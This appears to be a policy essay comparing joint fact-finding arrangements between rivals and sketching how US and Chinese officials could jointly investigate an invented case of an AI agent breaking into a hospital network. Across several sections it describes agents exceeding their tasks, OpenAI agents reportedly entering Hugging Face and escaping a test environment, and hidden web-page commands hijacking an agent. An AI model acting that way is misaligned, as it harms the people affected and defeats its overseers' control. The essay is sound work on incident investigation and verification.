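The channel could still face delays. Because the trade negotiators run the AI dialogue, a breakdown in the trade talks might halt the AI talks too. The truce in the trade war runs out on 10 January 2027. Even popular ideas can move slowly. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, but two months later they were still working on it, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times.

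The incident channel has neither passed nor failed the test of persistence set out earlier, because it has no known work to resume and no known incident has yet given either government a reason to refuse a call. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

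## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the eight arrangements, only four have met a crisis that gave a party a strong reason to leave.

| Case | Who investigated | Standing body? | Assigned blame? | Who controlled the evidence | Who could end it | Hardest crisis it met | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank inquiry, 1904–1905 | Five admirals, two of them from the rivals | No | Held Russia's admiral responsible | Both governments | Either government | Public contradiction of Russia's account | Uninterrupted, in a mild test |
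| US naval reviews, since 1972 | Officers from both sides | Yes | No | Each side brought its own records | Either government | Ukraine war (Russia); Pelosi's visit to Taiwan (China) | Soviet Union: suspended once and resumed. Russia: apparently ended. China: suspended and resumed |
| Nuclear compliance commissions, since 1972 | Delegates from both sides | Yes | No | The accuser had satellites, the accused had the site | Either government | Krasnoyarsk radar; Ukraine war | ABM Treaty commission: uninterrupted. New START commission: ended |
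| Joint nuclear test measurement, 1986–1990 | Scientists from both sides | No | No | Each side measured at the other's site | The host | None while it ran | Finished its work, untested |
| Israel–Lebanon Monitoring Group, 1996–2000 | Delegates from five governments | Yes | Only if unanimous | The governments, with some field checks | Israel, Lebanon or Syria | Bombing of power stations, February 2000 | Uninterrupted in 1997 and 1999, then ended |
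| Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), 2015–2017 | Independent professionals | No, one-year terms | Yes | Syria, witnesses and laboratories | Any permanent member of the Security Council | The Khan Shaykhun finding | Uninterrupted in 2016, then replaced |
| Hugging Face inquiries, 2026 | Both companies and outside researchers | No | Named whose agents they were, but did not judge the company | Mostly OpenAI | OpenAI, for the outside researchers | A draft that exposed gaps in OpenAI's data | Uninterrupted, in a mild test |
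| US–China AI channel, 2026 | Nobody yet | Planned | Not stated | Not stated | Either government | None known | Untested |

### The same rules, with different endings

Good rules can't be the whole explanation for survival, because three of these bodies survived one crisis and stopped in another though their rules had hardly changed. The naval reviews with Moscow continued after Afghanistan and Crimea, but apparently not after the invasion of Ukraine. The Israel–Lebanon group kept meeting through the shelling of Sidon in 1997 and broke up in 2000. Russia let the Security Council renew the JIM in 2016, after the JIM had blamed Syria for chlorine attacks, but vetoed its renewal a year later.

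The war in Ukraine allows the opposite comparison, because several arrangements between the United States and Russia faced it at the same time. The New START commission never met again, and the naval reviews seem to have stopped too. Russia kept sending treaty data for another year, and it apparently still sends notices of missile launches. All of these arrangements were routine and confidential, none assigned blame, and either side could stop any of them.

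The arrangements differed most noticeably in how much the two sides had to do together. A commission requires both delegations to meet, whereas either country can send a launch notice without the other's help. This is only one crisis, and the treaty data eventually stopped even though sending it required no meeting. Still, the arrangement that lasted best involved no joint work, which is discouraging for joint fact-finding.

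### A continuing shared interest

People can easily make this condition fit every case, because when an arrangement lasts, they tend to infer that the parties shared an interest. A fair test needs evidence of that interest from before the outcome.

Some of these arrangements survived a crisis, and others did not. In 1984, American delegates found the Soviet navy eager to save the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the reviews under it continued. Russia's ambassador praised Syria's chemical disarmament when he voted to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015. Two years later, the mechanism's main finding implied that the disarmament had been incomplete, and Russia blocked its renewal.

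The naval reviews with Russia are the best evidence that an interest in the subject isn't enough to keep talks going. Both navies still have good reason to avoid collisions, yet their reviews have apparently stopped. China also has pilots to protect, but it suspended its talks in 2022. For talks to continue, a government must want the meeting more than it wants to show its anger by cancelling it.

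Rivals must also expect their interest in the arrangement to last. Israel left the monitoring group in February 2000, three months before it withdrew from southern Lebanon, so it may already have cared less about rules for a war it was about to leave.

### Narrow remits and routine meetings

The cases give mixed support to the idea that a narrow remit helps an arrangement last. The narrow launch notices have lasted, while the ambitious joint early-warning centre in Moscow never opened. But a narrow remit did not protect the naval reviews or the JIM, and the ABM Treaty's commission, which could take up almost any compliance question, kept working through six years of argument about the Krasnoyarsk radar.

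The launch notices cover little and also require little of either side, so nobody can tell which of these explains why they lasted.

Routine meetings seem to help with recovery. The American and Soviet navies met late in 1985, the American and Russian navies skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met again the next year, and the talks with China resumed after twenty months. In each case the two sides had an agenda and a customary format to return to, which was not true after the JIM's mandate expired.

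A schedule doesn't stop a government from leaving. The New START commission also had a schedule, but Russia called off a session. A regular meeting may even give an angry government something convenient to cancel. The Israel–Lebanon group had no fixed schedule and met whenever someone complained, which kept it working through several very bad weeks in August 1997.

### Confidentiality and leaving out blame

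These two conditions occur together so often that we can't separate their effects using these cases. The next table lists the arrangements that faced a serious crisis, with the launch notices in a separate row.

| Arrangement | Routine meetings | Findings kept private | Blame left out | Persisted in its hardest crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian naval reviews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
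| US–China naval talks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a suspension |
| ABM Treaty commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New START commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Launch notices | No meetings | Yes | Yes | Apparently |
| Israel–Lebanon Monitoring Group | No | No | No | No |
| JIM | No | No | No | No |

Every arrangement that kept its findings private did not assign blame, while both that published their findings could. The milder cases follow the same pattern. The Dogger Bank admirals published a report that held a commander responsible, while the two governments that measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988 blamed nobody and never officially released the results.

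This is probably because an injured party that wants the world to know who did it has little use for a secret verdict, and a government that wants to avoid a verdict usually wants privacy too.

METR and Redwood's investigation for OpenAI is the only case in which the researchers published their findings but did not judge how the company had handled the incident. If that arrangement ever goes through a serious crisis, the outcome will be useful evidence about which of the two, publishing findings or judging conduct, affects whether such arrangements survive.

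Even taken as a pair, the two conditions predict survival rather poorly. Three of the five private arrangements persisted and neither of the public ones did, which looks impressive until one works out how easily it could happen by luck. If chance alone had picked the three survivors out of seven, all three would have been private with probability

(5/7) × (4/6) × (3/5) = 2/7,

or about 29%.

The public cases also suggest that a finding of blame need not end joint fact-finding. Israel and Lebanon both accepted condemnation and came back to the next meeting. Russia tolerated the JIM's early findings against its ally, and Britain and Russia both stayed to the end in Paris. The process seems able to survive a finding that only embarrasses the accused, but much less able to survive one that undermines something the accused or its protector has invested in, as the one on Khan Shaykhun did.

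### Who can close it

In almost every case in the first table, one party could stop the work on its own, usually by staying away. Because the cases vary so little on this point, they can't show whether removing that power would help.

The closest we have to a test is the OPCW team that replaced the JIM, because no state can veto its work. The team has lasted much longer than the JIM did, but it had poorer access while Assad was in power, so shielding a mandate from a veto doesn't guarantee access to the evidence.

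Whether an arrangement continues by default may matter more than who holds a veto. The JIM needed a vote to continue, whereas the 1972 naval agreement remains in force unless one side withdraws. Keeping the agreement in force has not produced a meeting, but the two navies could hold one at any time without negotiating anything first.

### What happens after ceasefires

Eight hand-picked cases can't settle much about six conditions, so research with larger samples is useful here. The best-known work is on ceasefires, where enemies often set up joint commissions to handle disputes about violations. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied why some ceasefires last. *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna 2007), a reprint of her main article, gives the example of the Arab-Israeli war of 1948, when one ceasefire failed within three months and the next lasted for years.

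The original article, *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), examines how long peace lasted after international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. It uses hazard analysis, a method also used to study patient survival, to estimate the chance that war will resume in a given period if it has not resumed already. When peace still holds at the end of the study, the analyst counts it as having lasted at least that long and can keep the case without guessing when peace will fail.

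Fortna found that stronger agreements made peace last longer. The measures that mattered included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from third parties, peacekeeping, and joint commissions for resolving disputes. Her explanation, which is similar to the noisy-monitoring model, is that these measures change incentives, reduce uncertainty about the other side's intentions, and deal with accidents before they lead to war.

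Fortna controlled for things that affect the odds of peace, such as how decisive the victory was, how heavy the war's losses were and how the two sides compared in strength. She did this to answer the objection that strong agreements only reflect how likely peace already was, since enemies who are tired of fighting sign them and would have kept the peace anyway. In her book *Peace Time*, she also found that states usually put more effort into ceasefires where peace is hardest to keep.

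If governments set up commissions mostly where ceasefires are hard to keep, simply comparing failure rates with and without commissions would make commissions look worse than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 hard ceasefires and 100 easy ones, and that a commission lowers the risk of failure from 60% to 40% in the hard cases and from 20% to 10% in the easy ones. If governments set up commissions in 80 of the hard cases but only 20 of the easy ones, 34% of the ceasefires with commissions would fail, compared with 28% of those without, even though commissions lowered the risk in both groups.

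| | With a commission | Failures | Without one | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 80 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Easy cases | 20 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| All cases | 100 | 34 | 100 | 28 |

Commissions help in both groups, yet overall 34% of ceasefires with a commission fail, compared with 28% of those without. Read alone, the totals in the bottom row would wrongly suggest that commissions make ceasefires more likely to fail. Comparing ceasefires within each group avoids this mistake.

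But a researcher can compare only what she can measure, such as the cost of a war, and two leaders' private wish for peace mostly leaves no record. If leaders who wanted peace were also readier to set up commissions, Fortna's estimates would be too favourable.

### A study that found almost no effect

In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) expanded Fortna's data to cover ceasefires from 1914 to 2001. They found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government, although this effect faded over time if the new government was a puppet rather than a democracy.

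This result is a serious challenge to Fortna because it covers her wars and adds older ones, but it doesn't quite refute her on joint commissions. It concerns the strength of agreements as a whole, and a commission could help even if the other clauses did nothing. It also combines all wars, so it can't show whether agreements help when both governments stay in power, which is the situation of rivals considering a joint inquiry. Still, two careful studies of overlapping wars disagree, so Fortna's finding is moderate support for joint commissions at best.

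*Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2020) compared matched ceasefires with and without outside pressure, using ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Military pressure was associated with longer peace and diplomatic pressure with breakdown, while economic pressure made no difference in the long run. Diplomats may get involved when a ceasefire is already failing in ways that the matching doesn't capture, which could explain the diplomatic result. Even so, the result doesn't support the hope that outsiders can talk unwilling parties into keeping a ceasefire.

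The other study, *Does Flexibility Promote the Implementation of Civil War Ceasefire Agreements*, reports more violations of agreements that had more provisions for flexibility. Third-party enforcement seemed to reduce violations, but that effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for flexibility. The paper's explanation is that such provisions are suited to parties that expect to keep dealing with each other, and parties to a civil war often don't. Rival states usually do, so the result may not apply to them. It does suggest that forgiving rules work badly between parties that expect no further dealings.

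All of this research measures whether fighting resumed or a party broke the terms, not whether a commission kept meeting. A commission can keep working during a war, as the Israel–Lebanon group did for three and a half years, and peace can hold long after a commission has stopped. Fortna's results are evidence that joint commissions may be worth having, but they provide very little evidence about which ones survive.

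### What makes arms control last

Research on arms control comes closer to that second question. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, examined three early attempts at nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow:

- In July 1955 Dwight Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other fly over its territory to check that it was not preparing for war. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, known as Open Skies, two weeks later.
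- Between 1958 and 1961 the two countries stopped nuclear testing while they negotiated a ban. The pause held for nearly three years and across two American presidencies, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.
- Between 1964 and 1966 they agreed on how far the United States could share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies without giving West Germany a bomb of its own. This opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

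McDonnell concludes that such cooperation is more likely to start and last when neither side thinks the other will gain an advantage from it, leaders care about the distant future, and cheating is hard to hide.

He chose failures as well as successes, which is better than studying successes alone. But three cases can't establish three causes, because almost any sensible list of causes would fit so few cases. He also started from American nuclear history and deliberately took cases from before arms control became routine, so none involves a standing body like the later commissions.

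His conditions are still useful because they are easier to check in advance than a "shared interest". The third fits the contrast between the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which was impossible to hide, and Russia's 9M729 missile. It fits Syria less well, because the investigators there lost their mandate despite strong evidence. The first condition helps explain the launch notices, which give neither side an advantage.

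McDonnell also advises officials to separate cooperation from other disputes and to avoid negotiating in public. The eight cases suggest that governments would find the first hard to do. China's talks with the US navy had no formal connection to Taiwan, and Russia's dispute with the United States over Ukraine had nothing to do with counting warheads. In both cases the angrier side linked the two issues, and no wording of an agreement could have prevented that.

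Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, disagrees with the usual advice on narrow remits. She assembled data on 43 arms control negotiations and the resulting agreements, and added studies of particular talks. Negotiators often limit an agreement's scope, scale and duration to reduce their risks. Nelson finds that these limits make an agreement easier to reach but less durable. Agreements that last tend to have a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures such as information exchanges.

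Her main example of success is the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. She attributes its survival through great political change to its intrusive confidence-building measures. In 2013 she was already discussing withdrawals and countermeasures that put its future in doubt, and Russia left the treaty altogether in 2023. Nelson also describes the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms as limited and short-lived. That fairly describes the interim agreement on missile launchers, but the ABM Treaty came out of the same talks and lasted thirty years.

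Nelson's finding is easier to reconcile than it looks with Alberque and colleagues' preference for modest agreements, because a body can have a small, well-defined job within a broad relationship that both sides badly want to keep. In 1989 the ABM Treaty commission was part of a wider programme of arms treaties that Moscow wanted. By 2022 the New START commission was part of a relationship in which Russia had very little to protect.

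### Missing cases

Arrangements that lasted for decades are usually better documented than those that lapsed after two meetings, because they have been commemorated at anniversaries, described by retired admirals and studied in doctoral dissertations. A useless feature can therefore look valuable because it appears in the lasting arrangements, when the ones that lapsed may have had it too.

The cases compared here may make confidentiality look more effective than it is, because they are mostly ones that somebody thought worth writing about, and private failures are easily missed. Suppose, for example, that ten of twenty private arrangements and ten of twenty public ones survive, so privacy makes no difference. Historians find all twenty survivors and eight of the ten public failures, which made the news, but only two of the ten private failures. Among the cases they find, 10 of 12 private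 arrangements survived (83%), compared with 10 of 18 public ones (56%).

Refused inquiries leave even less of a record. Historians remember the US refusal of a joint inquiry into the Maine because a war followed, and the Soviet rejection of Open Skies because a president had announced the proposal at a summit. Most other refusals probably survive only as a line in a diplomatic note, and some inquiries may never have been formally proposed.

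The features that make an inquiry acceptable may also shorten its life, as the JIM's expiry date probably did. Nelson's finding about limited agreements is similar. Comparing inquiries that took place can show how each design fared, but not how many inquiries a tougher design would have prevented.

Finally, a body can survive because it has stopped doing anything important. The UN's unused Panel for Inquiry and Conciliation is the extreme case, and START's commission avoided a quarrel over the RS-24 missile by not pursuing the issue. A commission that no longer does its work fails the test of persistence, but outsiders often can't tell when this has happened because the meetings are private.

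A better check is when a body last told one of its parties something that party didn't want to hear. There are clear examples from the Dogger Bank admirals, the Israel–Lebanon group, the JIM, and METR and Redwood. There are none on the public record from the US–China naval talks, although the officers may be much franker in private. The JIM lasted 27 months and the Israel–Lebanon group three and a half years, while the private naval reviews with Moscow ran for 48 years. Speaking plainly may have shortened the first two, but both also worked in the middle of a war, so their early ends are weak evidence that it did.

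## How rival labs and governments could analyse an AI incident together

The admissions system of a large Chinese hospital stops working, and ambulances have to go elsewhere for six hours. The hospital's technicians find that an intruder used a staff password to move between servers much faster than a person could type. The intruder's traffic comes from computers rented by an American AI company, and officials in Beijing suspect an attack.

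This incident is invented, although OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in a similar way. The promised US–China channel would cover only the first telephone call, but older inquiries and recent research provide most of what the later steps would need.

The investigators would have three explanations to consider:

- Malfunction: the agent had an ordinary task and strayed into the hospital.
- Misuse: a customer of the company told the agent to break in.
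- State direction: an American government agency was behind it, perhaps posing as a customer.

### The first two days

The Chinese contact gives his American counterpart the times, the network addresses and an urgent request to save everything. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy brief, would have the two governments report serious AI incidents within 48 hours. An incident would count if it killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The hospital incident meets the last test. But the 48 hours would run from the incident itself, and OpenAI needed a week to link its agents to Hugging Face.

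Saving the logs is urgent because companies routinely delete them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept users' inputs and its models' outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of all storage. If the customer using the agent had opted out, the most important evidence might be gone before anyone asked for it.

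The hospital has to preserve evidence too. Its technicians will want to wipe the infected machines and start admitting patients again, so they should copy the disks first. Both sides should also record the difference between their clocks. If the hospital's clock is four minutes slow, its records could show the break-in happening before the agent sent the command. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of incident reporting that draws on 23 experts, lists inconsistent clocks among the technical problems.

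### What a hash can prove

On the first day, before anyone has agreed to share anything, each side can send the other a cryptographic hash of its logs. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. When investigators receive the logs weeks later, they can compute the hash again, and a match shows that nobody has altered the logs since the first day.

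The hash can't show what happened before the company computed it. Suppose 40 transcripts of the agent's work concern the hospital, and the company deletes the three worst before computing the hash. The other 37 will still match, and so would a transcript that somebody made up beforehand.

The company can reduce this problem by hashing its logs every hour, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It would hash the new logs together with the previous hour's hash and deposit the result with an outside body. Anyone who wanted to remove a transcript would then have to do it within the hour, usually before knowing that it mattered. Hourly hashes protect much better against a later cover-up than against an intrusion planned in advance, because the planners could still keep their work out of the logs.

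The company will also want to hand over the hospital transcripts without revealing those of its other customers. It can do this with a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The company hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it sends on the first day. To prove later that a transcript was in the set, it supplies the transcript and one neighbouring hash from each level. For a million transcripts this takes only 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. (The company should add a random number to each record beforehand. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short record, hash the guess and see whether it matched.)

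To find out whether the company's logs are complete, investigators need records that the company doesn't control, such as the hospital's own logs. They can pick a random sample of the intruder's commands from the hospital's logs and look for each one in the company's transcripts, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's message board. This check would also expose commands that the hospital had invented.

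### Too small for the treaty methods

Researchers have proposed other ways to check completeness, mainly for future treaties on AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, outsiders check it, and the centre then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the total computing work expected, using instruments such as power meters, and comparing it with the work declared.

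This is much too coarse for the hospital case. If the data centre has 10,000 chips and the accounting is accurate to within 1%, 2,400 of its 240,000 daily chip-hours could go missing without anyone noticing. An agent that used eight chips for six hours would take up 48 chip-hours, so fifty such agents could go undetected. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to thousands of chips running for months, so this isn't a fault in their research.

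### Questions, people and access

The two governments now need a team and a list of questions. Suppose that each names three specialists, and those six choose a chair from a third country. Ezell and colleagues offer a useful way to organise the questions, because they sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- System factors come from how the company built the agent, including its training and the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools).
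- Contextual factors come from the task and the surroundings, such as a password that someone has left in a public file.
- Cognitive errors are mistakes in the agent's own work, such as overlooking a warning or misunderstanding a request.

The team would ask which model was running, what the customer had requested, what the agent read and did, and why the admissions system stopped. It would leave questions of compensation to lawyers.

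Access will be the hardest part to negotiate. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the most readily available methods, but warn that devices built into or attached to chips could probably be tricked unless much more research goes into securing them. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. They add that physical access can often make up for missing technology, which is encouraging for an inquiry that needs to visit only one company and one hospital.

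| Form of access | What it could check | Usable now? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with engineers | Who knew what, and when | Yes | Internal disputes, and staff who speak frankly |
| Redacted transcripts | The main sequence of events | Yes | Little, but the company chooses what to remove |
| Full transcripts, read on site | Instructions, reasoning and commands | Yes | Customers' data and clues to training methods |
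| Rerun on the company's machines | How the model behaves | Yes, if the visitors trust the machines | The model's weaknesses |
| Rerun in a secure enclave | The same, with proof that it is the right model | In basic form, but perhaps not secure against a state | Little, unless someone breaks the enclave |
| Rerun in a data centre that both sides trust | The same, without relying on the company | No | The model itself, if security fails |
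| Power meters and network taps | Whether the chips did undeclared work | No | The scale and timing of all the company's work |
| A copy of the hospital's network | Whether the company's account fits | Yes | Patients' records and the hospital's defences |

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. The last row of the table matters as much as the others because the hospital may treat senior officials whose files China will not want American specialists to read.

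In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are pessimistic about this sort of checking. They note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, while methods for reading a model's inner workings can't yet provide conclusive evidence. Their objection holds for predicting what a model will do, but an inquiry into a past break-in has more evidence to draw on, since both networks recorded what passed between them.

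### Running the model again

One use of a supervised rerun is to test whether the transcripts are genuine. The investigators give the model the recorded inputs and check whether it produces roughly the recorded outputs. The match may not be word for word, because a model's outputs are partly random and small rounding differences between chips can change them. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this variation. A transcript written by a person instead of the model would probably still stand out.

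A cleverer forger would keep running the real model on a harmless invented task until it happened to break into a copy of the hospital's network. The transcript of that run would pass the test, so the investigators would also have to compare its times and commands with the hospital's logs.

The other use is to find out how often the model misbehaves when given this task. For this, the team needs the same model version, settings, scaffolding and tools, and a copy of the hospital's network. The team should physically disconnect the copy from the outside world, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in 2026. The two sides should also practise the procedure on a harmless task and agree on how to count the results, much as the American and Soviet teams agreed on their instruments before the nuclear tests of 1988.

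Suppose that the agent breaks into somebody's network once in every thousand attempts at this task. The investigators run it 200 times and nothing happens. The chance of that is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so a clean result is what they should expect even if the fault is real. They would need about 3,000 clean runs before the chance fell to 5%. And if customers had set the agent similar tasks 5,000 times that month, at least one break-in was almost certain (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). Company lawyers and suspicious officials could both misuse a short rerun, by claiming either that the model is safe or that somebody must have ordered the attack.

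### Which facts would settle it?

Much of the evidence that seems most incriminating in the first few days would not distinguish between the three explanations.

| Evidence | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder's addresses and passwords match the company's records | The company's agent did it | All three explanations |
| The intrusion came during a political crisis | Very little | All three explanations |
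| The company was slow to report it | Very little, since it may not have known | All three explanations |
| The customer's instructions don't mention the hospital | Malfunction | Whether someone else misled the agent |
| A web page that the agent read contained hidden commands | An outsider hijacked the agent | Who the outsider was |
| The customer's instructions name the hospital as a target | Misuse or state direction | Whether the customer was working for a government |
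| The same task led other agents into unrelated networks, some of them American | Malfunction | Whether someone knew of the fault and exploited it |
| The agent searched for particular patients | Spying or blackmail | Whether criminals or a government wanted the files |
| Orders or payments came from an intelligence agency | State direction | Who approved them |

The agent's written reasoning would help with several of these, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

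Malfunction and misuse are fairly easy to tell apart if the customer's instructions survive and are genuine. State direction is much harder to prove or rule out, because the proof would be in an intelligence agency's files, which no government will open to a rival, and an innocent government can't prove that no such file exists. The team should report only whether it found any sign of state direction in the evidence it examined. Each government's intelligence service can then make its own judgement, with much better facts than it had on the first night.

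### A report that both sides can sign

Imagine that the team finds a malfunction. The customer had asked for a comparison of medical equipment prices. The agent found a password that one of the hospital's suppliers had left in a public file, used it to look up what the hospital paid, and overloaded a server that the admissions system shared. The report might record that:

- all seven members agree that the company's agent entered the hospital, and that the customer had not asked it to;
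- all seven agree that the supplier had exposed the password;
- five think the agent stopped the admissions system by accident, while two Chinese members think too few logs survive to tell;
- all seven found no sign of state direction, but the Chinese members add that they could not examine American intelligence records.

Adopting findings by majority and recording dissents, as the Dogger Bank inquiry did, would stop either government from blocking the report. The finding about the password would also help, because it would give the American side something to discuss besides its own company's failure.

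The agreement should set a date for a second meeting, perhaps six months later. At that meeting, the company would repeat the rerun to show that its repair works, and the hospital would show that it had changed its passwords. Both would keep their logs until then. The meeting should go ahead unless both governments cancel it, because a body that needs a new vote to continue is easy to shut down, as Russia showed when it vetoed the renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism.

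### Korean Air Lines 007 and the missing tapes

The usual model for such an inquiry is air accident investigation. Under international rules, these investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative.

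Korean Air Lines flight 007 shows how the model works when a suspect has the evidence. A Soviet fighter shot the airliner down in September 1983, killing all 269 people on board, and Moscow claimed that the plane had been on an American spying mission. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (Martynov, 1992), a review of the Soviet archives, records that Moscow told Washington it had further information but would keep it secret. According to minutes held by the Wilson Center, the head of the KGB told Mikhail Gorbachev that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, had no right to discuss the incident.

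ICAO investigated anyway, but it lacked the flight recorders. Soviet searchers had found them on 20 October 1983, and the Kremlin denied this for years, according to The Moscow Times' *Koreans Japanese Want More From KAL Data*. Without them, ICAO could only list possible reasons why the airliner had flown so far off course.

Boris Yeltsin's government began releasing documents on the KAL shootdown in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release* reported that the documents contradicted the earlier Soviet account. ICAO's governing council decided that December to complete its investigation, according to ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993), and Russia handed over the original tapes in Paris on 8 January 1993.

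The team had four full-time and two part-time members. French experts read the flight recorders under ICAO's authority, and a Canadian laboratory read the tapes from Soviet command posts. Observers from the United States, Russia, Japan and South Korea attended technical meetings with the aircraft's manufacturer and discussed the findings with the team in May. When South Korea asked for a simulation of the flight, Korean Air hosted one in Seoul.

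The investigators authenticated the tapes by examining them physically and comparing them with American, Japanese and Soviet recordings, and they found no contradictions. A team might authenticate an AI company's logs in much the same way. The United States wanted to help, but it could supply only certified copies of the air traffic control tapes from Anchorage, because the originals were no longer available by then.

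The report found that the crew flew off course because they had not noticed that the autopilot was holding a constant compass heading instead of following the planned route. It also found that Soviet commanders mistook the airliner for an American reconnaissance plane without making exhaustive efforts to identify it, and that nobody tried to call it on the emergency radio frequency. The investigators noted where they had only one government's word for something, such as what Japan's military radar operators had known. ICAO's *Resolution Adopted by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1993) closed the investigation on 14 June and lifted the restriction on the report.

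The team waited more than nine years for the tapes, then finished its report 140 days after receiving them. The rules gave ICAO no way to make Moscow cooperate, and Moscow cooperated only because its government changed. The team could still analyse the tapes because somebody had kept them. If an AI company deleted its logs after 30 days, a later government could not release them.

The findings also did not end the argument over blame. A later Russian report still named the crew's mistake as the main cause, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007*.

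### Would air accident rules suit AI?

Knake and Shostack, in *Trust but Verify*, propose a similar arrangement for cyber incidents between states. A country that suffered an attack could ask for an international team, which would rely heavily on private experts because so few people have the necessary skills. The team would issue initial findings quickly and a full report later.

One cited example is the investigation of a cyberattack that cut off thirty electricity substations in Ukraine in December 2015. American officials and private specialists helped Ukraine investigate, and two of the specialists published a detailed report on the attackers' methods but did not identify the attackers. The case is a good precedent for bringing in experts quickly but a weaker one for cooperation between rivals, because Ukraine investigated with its friends, and Russia, which Ukraine blamed, took no part.

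Knake and Shostack also want their teams to name the attacker, so that other countries can impose penalties. This gives up the most attractive feature of the air accident model, which is that investigators don't assign blame. The American company in the hospital case would be much less willing to share its logs if the report might lead to sanctions. The US Air Force avoids this problem by having a safety board and an accident board investigate an accident separately, with different goals. Governments could likewise keep any criminal or intelligence inquiry separate from the joint investigation.

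Deciding who leads would be awkward. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and it usually has the wreckage. Under the same rule, China would lead the hospital inquiry, but most of the evidence would be in the United States. A leading country can hand the job to another, as Ukraine did when it asked the Netherlands to investigate the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight 17. It can also keep the lead and bring in foreign experts. After flight 370 disappeared in 2014, Malaysia formed a team with experts from China, Britain and the United States. Either approach might make the hospital inquiry acceptable to the United States.

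AI also differs from aviation in its records, since airliners carry standard recorders while every AI company keeps its logs in its own way. And the aviation industry wanted investigations because frequent crashes were holding back its growth. Knake and Shostack blame the lack of a similar investigation board for cyber incidents mainly on technology companies, which fear that outsiders will judge their decisions with hindsight.

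### What stops laboratories from sharing

Competing laboratories have a reason to study the hospital incident together, because if a hidden command on a web page misled one company's agent, it might mislead the others' too. But Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings. A company's lawyers can also give it three good reasons not to share them.

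Liability is probably the most pressing problem. Anything the company writes about its mistakes may help the hospital, or a patient's family, to sue it. In aviation, American law keeps the safety board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, though people can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would encourage companies to be frank while still letting injured people seek compensation.

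Competition law is less of an obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. The American competition authorities said in 2014 that it should not prevent companies from sharing genuine information about cyber threats. The legal risk grows if companies also discuss prices, customers or release dates. An agreement among laboratories to delay their next models until an inquiry ended might improve safety but still look like a cartel.

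Trade secrets are harder to protect, because a rival's engineer will remember what she has read. A few thousand transcripts of a model's reasoning could even help a competitor train its own model by distillation. Instead of sending their own engineers, rivals could nominate outside specialists or submit tests for a neutral team to run.

NASA is a good example of a neutral body in aviation. Pilots and other staff can report near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes what it learns. It cannot punish people who report, and it gives them a receipt that counts in their favour if the aviation regulator takes disciplinary action. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, according to Knake and Shostack.

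Laboratories already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum is a sensible way to warn competitors about the web page, but letting them examine the evidence would be a much bigger step. Its founders are also all American, so it is not an obvious place to involve a Chinese laboratory.

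### Reports that companies already have to file

Governments could also share incident reports that the law already requires. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the code asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which a joint team would want to read first.

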